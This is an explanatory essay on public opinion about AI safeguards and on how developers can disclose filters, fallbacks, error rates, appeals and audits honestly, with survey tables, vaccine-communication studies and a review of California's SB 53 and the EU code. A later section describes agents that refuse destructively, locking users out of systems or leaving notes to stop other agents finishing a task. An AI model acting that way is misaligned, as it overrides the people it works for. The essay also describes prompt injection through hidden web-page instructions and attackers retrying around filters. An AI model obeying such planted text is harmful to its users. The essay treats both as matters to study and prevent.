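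Because posts couldn't establish the cause, De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold, and others imagined one that changed nothing. Average mourning, on a 100-point scale, was 51 with the cold companion and 8 with the unchanged one. When the company also offered to restore the old version, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39.

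The same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made these people wonder whether the update had changed something they couldn't see. If so, an offer meant to reassure can arouse suspicion, as privacy notices sometimes do. However, no participant was told that the change was for safety, so the experiment tests the effect of a companion losing its warmth rather than the effect of a safeguard.

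### What people want AI to refuse

Surveys, which reach people who never post, show wide support for safeguards. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Both samples came from online panels, with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. Participants rated "how important the following criteria are for you when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

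| Goal | Description | US | Germany |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Bias correction | Efforts to find and reduce bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Aspirational values | Encouraging positive values and an ideal picture of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Germans rated safety highest, while Americans rated accuracy highest. Both groups were least enthusiastic about AI that promotes an ideal picture of society, which may help explain why Google's invisible adjustments to Gemini's pictures caused such anger. People who valued free speech more also rated safety measures as slightly more important, though they might be expected to resent filters.

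Participants gave these ratings without having to choose between a safer chatbot and one that answers more questions, and hardly anyone is likely to call safety unimportant in the abstract. The ratings also measure what people look for in a product, not whether they believe companies provide it.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked about specific limits. Between 1 and 5 April 2026, the polling company asked 1,082 US adult citizens whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do various things. Each person saw a random 10 of the 15 items. This is a selection of the results:

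| AI tools may... | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 21% | 59% |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
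| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Advise on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

Most surprisingly, a chatbot that followed the majority's view on medical information would refuse to explain what a blood test measures, the kind of refusal that infuriated users of Fable 5. Some respondents may have pictured bad advice rather than a harmless explanation. Still, YouGov's figures give little support to the idea that most Americans think AI has too many limits.

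### Confidence in the companies

Support for limits goes with little confidence in the companies that would apply them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. One question asked how much confidence people had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 25% said "some", and 59% said "not too much" or "none". A matching question asked about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the share with little or no confidence, with independents counted under the party they lean towards:

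| | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **In companies:** all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| **In the government:** all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

Low confidence in companies was as common in August 2024, before OpenAI introduced safety routing, as in February 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5. The disputes over routing and Fable 5 therefore can't explain why most Americans felt this way. Although the overall share held steady, it moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats. A Republican president took office between the surveys, so answers about AI probably reflect people's politics as well as anything the companies did.

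About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so most of these non-users have presumably never had a chatbot refuse a request. When Pew asked them why they don't use chatbots, 54% said worry about personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same about distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Pew's list of possible reasons did not include refusals or strict filters, so the survey can't show whether safeguards discouraged anyone from using chatbots.

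Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Overall trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024, which fits Pew's finding of no change over a longer period. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so frustration with a bank's chatbot could lower the figure as much as dishonesty by an AI developer.

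The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a rough check on whether the Fable 5 dispute changed opinion. The center surveyed US adults from 17 February to 20 March and again from 16 June to 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. In the second survey, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The share who answered "too much" was also 8% in the first survey, and among heavy users of AI it rose only from 5% to 6%.

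The second round began a week after the release of Fable 5, when complaints about its filters were recent. If those complaints had turned many people against restrictions, the "too much" figure would probably have risen. But few Americans use Claude, and a person can want looser filters in a chatbot and stricter laws for the company that makes it.

Low trust is also far from universal. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose over the year in nearly every country it tracked. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trusted these products exceeded the share who distrusted them by about 50 percentage points on average. Distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Trust in the same products therefore varies widely between countries, even though their safeguards are broadly similar.

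### Wanting safeguards and distrusting their owners

The public wants AI companies to block more, yet has little trust in them. These views are compatible, just as people can want airport security, resent losing a bottle of shampoo to it, and distrust the contractor who runs the scanners. One woman whom YouGov interviewed about AI wanted strict rules from governments and a global watchdog, partly because she distrusted the companies. She said they "should have no involvement because I do not trust them", since profit would influence their decisions.

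In early 2026, 65% of American adults told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 59% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in AI companies. If both figures are right, at least 24% hold both opinions, because the two percentages add up to 124. By the same calculation, at least 32% want the government to do more but have little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

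In research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that majorities supported government regulation of AI, rules shared between companies and testing by independent experts. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 23% of respondents trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to make ethical decisions, compared with 47% for providing accurate information. An AI that refuses a request on moral grounds is therefore making a kind of decision that most respondents did not trust it to make.

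The general support and the particular complaints may also come partly from different people. In YouGov's April survey, 42% said they had never used AI for health advice and would not consider it. They could support a ban on medical answers and lose nothing. Chatbot Arena users, who voted heavily against refusals, had asked for something and not received it. But non-users can't account for all the support, since 63% of heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey also said the government had done too little.

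People may also change their minds about a safeguard when it inconveniences them. A survey by the non-profit Fathom, reported in Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), found that Americans wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go. For example, a student may support a filter against biological weapons but become angry when it blocks a question about protein.

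Researchers have little evidence on how often that happens, because they usually study posts and surveys separately. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% used surveys and 4.4% analysed social media. A panel like Annenberg's could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking the same people, every few months, whether an AI system had refused a request or switched them to another model, and how much they trusted the company behind it. Researchers could then see whether trust fell after a refusal or was already low.

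## How developers can disclose safeguards honestly

Developers have to decide what to tell people about their safeguards before better studies are available, and what they want the disclosure to achieve. A company may want to win trust, or it may want people to judge its system correctly, even if some of them then stop relying on it. O'Neill's point that only the trustworthy deserve more trust favours the second aim.

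Winning trust conflicts with helping people judge a system correctly when the truth is unflattering. If a filter stops 60% of skilled attackers, publishing that figure informs readers but will make some of them think less of the product, so a company that wants trust will write "industry-leading protection" instead. Other wording also raises trust without informing anyone, such as the goodwill statements in the privacy experiments or the partial compliance that participants found fairly transparent. A company that picks whichever notice scores highest on trust will tend to choose wording like this. It could instead check whether readers of the notice know which model answered them and how often the filter is wrong.

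### What happened when vaccine messages admitted drawbacks

Health authorities faced the same conflict during the COVID-19 pandemic, because being honest about a vaccine's drawbacks could discourage people from taking it even when it would protect them. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans and Danes, with more than 13,000 participants in total. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, while others read a transparent message that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones.

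Being open about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it, but it led to more trust in the health authorities than a vague message did. The vague message did not raise acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explains that vague messages make people feel that someone may be misleading them. He calls the hesitancy that follows an open message "reason-based", meaning that the authorities can still answer it with reasons.

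Petersen and colleagues compared messages at one moment, while a later British experiment tested what happens when a confident message turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that the best new research put the figure nearer 40%.

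The researchers had expected the confident announcement to be more popular at first, but the two groups trusted the representative equally (d = 0.01). After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of d = 0.34. The average person in that group then trusted the representative about as much as someone at the 37th percentile of the other group. The 40% figure was outside the cautious speaker's range too, which suggests that admitting uncertainty helps even when the estimate is wrong. However, the confident speaker had also promised that restrictions would end, while the cautious one had only hoped so, and the broken promise may account for part of the gap.

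Stedtnitz et al. found a similar pattern in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people doubt the statistics or refuse the vaccine. When the results later turned out worse than expected but within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine. In a British trial summarised by the Harvard School of Public Health, readers found a message that balanced benefits and risks no less trustworthy than a persuasive one. The balanced message was slightly more trustworthy to people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine, who are probably the readers most like sceptical chatbot users.

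Admitting doubt can also mislead people. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped saying clearly that vaccines have no link with autism and began to emphasise that nobody could rule out a link. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans were shown the old version, the new version or neither. People who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the health authority less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The researchers accept openness about uncertainty but want it to be in proportion to the evidence.

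Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024), however, describe a literature in which admitting uncertainty has sometimes built trust, sometimes caused confusion and sometimes had no clear effect. Customers may also read an AI company's candour as a sales technique because, unlike a health authority, it has a product to sell. Developers can still take two rules from the experiments: admit the drawbacks they know about, and promise no more than their tests support. Saying "No filter is perfect" follows neither rule, because it is true of every filter and gives no information about the developer's own.

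### Hiding a safeguard and hiding its weak points

An AI company can tell people about a filter without revealing the wording that gets past it, just as a shop can post a sign about its cameras without publishing their blind spots. Withholding that wording harms honest users very little, but hiding the filter itself harms them much more, because they can't allow for a limit they don't know about.

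Companies have few good reasons to hide that a safeguard exists. An attacker who wants a weapon recipe will discover the filter at the first refusal. Announcing a safeguard may make the model seem more dangerous, as precautions did for phone masts, but that effect was small, and if the model really is dangerous, the announcement leaves readers better informed. A short delay might be justified while the company fixes a vulnerability that the announcement would reveal.

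The company should also describe what triggers the safeguard, at least by subject. A plainer description in OpenAI's routing plan would have made the routing less surprising to ChatGPT users. The company has good reason to withhold exact phrases, scores and training examples, because an attacker could use them to write a request that gets past the safeguard. Apple had an even better reason to keep its database of abuse images unreadable.

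Developers have the strongest reason to disclose what a safeguard does to an answer, because a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Anthropic reversed its hidden limit on Fable 5 within two days of the release. It did have a real reason to hide the limit, since an attacker who sees a notice knows to try again. In the earlier invented example, someone with a 10% chance per attempt had an 88% chance of success after 20 attempts. If the company showed every notice but paused the account for review after five flags, the chance would fall to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Attackers can open more accounts, and a chemistry teacher would also soon reach five flags, but a limit on retries at least slows attackers down without deceiving anyone.

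Developers should word error rates carefully because the same filter can have several. The classifier in the earlier invented example was right about 99% of all requests but wrong about 99% of those it flagged. A marketing department will pick the first figure, even though a nurse whose question has just triggered the filter needs the second. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, counts correct and mistaken interruptions together, so it isn't an error rate. Developers often can't know whether a flagged request was harmless, so they should publish a range for the error rate and explain how they checked. They could reasonably withhold a breakdown that shows attackers which filter misses the most.

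Users should know how long the company keeps flagged conversations, who can read them and when it may contact the police. Some people learned only in August 2025 that OpenAI's reviewers might read what they had told ChatGPT. Disclosing these practices can make users more wary. Several testers kept their private questions away from Fable 5 because of its 30-day storage rule, and in experiments, formal privacy notices have lowered trust. But disclosure is meant to let users make an informed choice, and these testers did. A company could still withhold the particular signs that make its reviewers suspect an attack.

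There is less evidence on appeals. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the offer to restore an old AI companion helped people whose companion had changed but unsettled the others. Companies should therefore probably offer a review when they notify a user of a particular flag, since that user already knows that something has happened. The notice should say who can appeal, how long it takes and what they must provide. Some users, like the engineer who wanted an exemption from Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, would rather switch models than wait or send in a passport. Reviewers may need to keep their detailed reasons private, because a patient attacker could learn from them.

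When companies disclose a safeguard, they have the most reason to leave out how it benefits them commercially. Fable 5's hidden limit also held back Anthropic's competitors, and critics inferred a commercial motive. Admitting the benefit might help, since a company with bad motives would rather not draw attention to them, or it might suggest a selfish motive to readers who hadn't thought of one. Trade secrecy can justify withholding how much money a safeguard saves, but it hardly justifies hiding that the safeguard saves money at all.

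The vaccine studies are most relevant to disclosing what a safeguard fails to stop. A company could publish the share of expert attackers who got past a filter and the kind of help they obtained. It shouldn't publish a working jailbreak before fixing the weakness, as Anthropic withheld the details of software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. But it can say that an unfixed weakness exists, how serious it is and when the company expects to publish more.

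### Stopping without acting against the user

These disclosures cover only cases where the system declines or weakens an answer. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, can do more. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system that refuses should stop and tell the user, and should never take action against them. Its examples of destructive refusals include an agent that locks people out of their own system and one that leaves notes to stop other agents from finishing the task. The company may still ban an account or call the police, but people at the company should make that decision.

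The security argument is the most persuasive. An outsider can trigger a refusal by planting text where an agent will read it. If the agent locks out anyone who looks like a criminal, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out by making them look like one, perhaps with a forged email. The post gives the hypothetical example of a false alarm during hospital maintenance that leads an agent to lock the medical records while doctors are treating patients. Determined criminals can avoid such lockouts by running their agents in isolated environments, so most of the harm falls on legitimate users.

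The post also counts some fallbacks as destructive. Suppose an agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions about hacking. The safeguard detects the hacking content and switches the task to a weaker model, which is more likely to follow the hidden instructions. A notice about the switch doesn't help much if nobody is watching the screen, so the agent should pause.

The post also argues that a model which learns to sabotage users in extreme cases may sabotage them in other cases too. This is plausible, but the post offers no experiment to support it. Stopping can also do damage, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database. An agent that stops openly therefore needs a safe point at which to stop, and should report what it has and hasn't finished.

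### Where people will see it

| Place | Who reads it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the moment of use | The person affected | What happened to this answer, and what they can do about it |
| Launch post | Customers, journalists and the interested public | Every safeguard, its subject, how often it interrupts people and whom it benefits |
| System card | Researchers, officials and competitors | Test methods, error rates, failures and outside results |

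An accurate disclosure can still fail to inform users if it appears in the wrong place. Anthropic publicly disclosed its hidden limit in the system card, and OpenAI disclosed its routing plan in a company announcement, but neither company told users when these measures changed an answer.

Notices shown during use have to be short, because few users would read a series of cards like the ones Zhou and colleagues tested every time a filter interrupts them. A sensible notice gives the main facts in the chat window and links to the rest.

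### How an outside audit makes a claim checkable

An auditor can verify a company's error rate, which a reader can't do from a system card. Suppose a developer claims that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless requests, and an auditor tests it with 300 harmless requests that the developer has never seen. If the filter flags none of them, the claim is probably right, because a filter with a true error rate of 1% would let all 300 through only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The result applies only to the sort of request in the sample, so a test with 300 cooking questions wouldn't show how the filter treats requests from nurses.

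Hidden limits are much harder to audit from outside. Anthropic estimated that the one in Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and might then mistake the weakened answer for an ordinary bad one. The auditor needs access to the company's records, or to a version of the model without the limit to compare both versions' answers to the same questions.

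Giving outside auditors this kind of access also eases the conflict between openness and security. An auditor can read the exact rules, try to defeat them and publish a conclusion without revealing the method used to defeat them. An outside auditor could have checked whether the database for Apple's scanner contained anything except abuse images, though a government might still have added something later.

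An audit of safeguards will persuade a sceptic only if the auditor is independent. The EU code of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The party must also be free to reach its own conclusions, with contractual safeguards to protect that freedom. An auditor whom the company pays may have trouble meeting the first condition, and one who needs the company's permission to publish would have trouble meeting the second. Developers can let readers judge the auditor's independence by disclosing who paid, what the auditor could see and who approved the final text.

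### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

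| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially changed model | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What they say about safeguards | How they reduce catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments | High-level descriptions of the safeguards and of the risk assessment results |
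| What they may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| What only officials receive | Regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards, on request |

SB 53 has some useful rules about honesty. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the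 full text for five years. The EU code's measure on publication doesn't similarly require developers to explain removals.

SB 53 is weaker on audits than it may sound. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to report how far those assessors were involved with each model, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting no involvement at all. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them, and says California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of independent experts is.

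Pho (2026) also reported, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI systems, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought this was a mistake. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

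The publication rules in SB 53 and the code would not have required a notice in the chat window when Fable 5 weakened an answer. SB 53 requires developers to publish generally applicable restrictions on a model's use, but they can do so in a larger document such as a system card. The law's duties also concern catastrophic risk, so they barely apply to a swearing filter or the routing of sad messages. Developers still decide whether to tell users about a way to appeal or a commercial motive.

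### A fallback notice, rewritten

Suppose a company sells a model called Pro and hands flagged biology questions to a weaker one called Basic. A student asks how enzymes work, and this invented notice appears under the answer:

> To keep everyone safe, we've optimised this response for you.

The sentence is friendly and tells the student almost nothing. "Optimised" is also misleading, because the answer is probably worse. An honest version might read:

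> Our biology filter flagged this question, so Basic answered it instead of Pro. Basic makes more mistakes on difficult questions. The filter covers most of biology because it can't yet pick out weapons questions reliably, and most of the questions it flags are harmless. We keep flagged questions for 30 days, and our safety staff may read them. You can ask for a review, which takes about two days and needs no identity documents.

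| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Our biology filter" replaces "to keep everyone safe" | The student learns which safeguard acted and on what subject |
| "Basic answered it instead of Pro" replaces "optimised" | The student knows that the answer came from another model |
| "Makes more mistakes on difficult questions" | The student can decide whether to check a textbook |
| "Most of the questions it flags are harmless" | This gives the error rate that matters to someone just flagged, and avoids an accusation |
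| "30 days" and "may read them" | The student can decide what to type next |
| The offer of a review, with its conditions | The student can weigh the effort before starting |

The notice leaves out the words that triggered the filter and the score they received, since those would help an attacker more than the student. A linked page could carry the less urgent facts: "In outside tests, 4 of 50 experts got past this filter. Basic is cheaper for us to run than Pro, so we charge the lower price when it answers." The page would not describe how the four experts got past the filter. Charging the lower price reassures customers more than admitting that Basic is cheaper to run, because it removes the profit they would otherwise suspect.

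All of these sentences must be true of the product, and the company must update them when it retrains the filter. Five sentences may be too many for someone in a hurry. The first two matter most, so the chat window could show those and collapse the rest. To choose between versions, the company could assign them to users at random, ask which model had answered, and ask again a month later about trust in the model and in the company.

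An agent working unattended needs a different notice, because switching to Basic mid-job could be risky. It could write, "Our security filter flagged a file I was reading, so I've stopped. I had copied 40 of 60 records and deleted nothing. Do you want to continue with Basic?"
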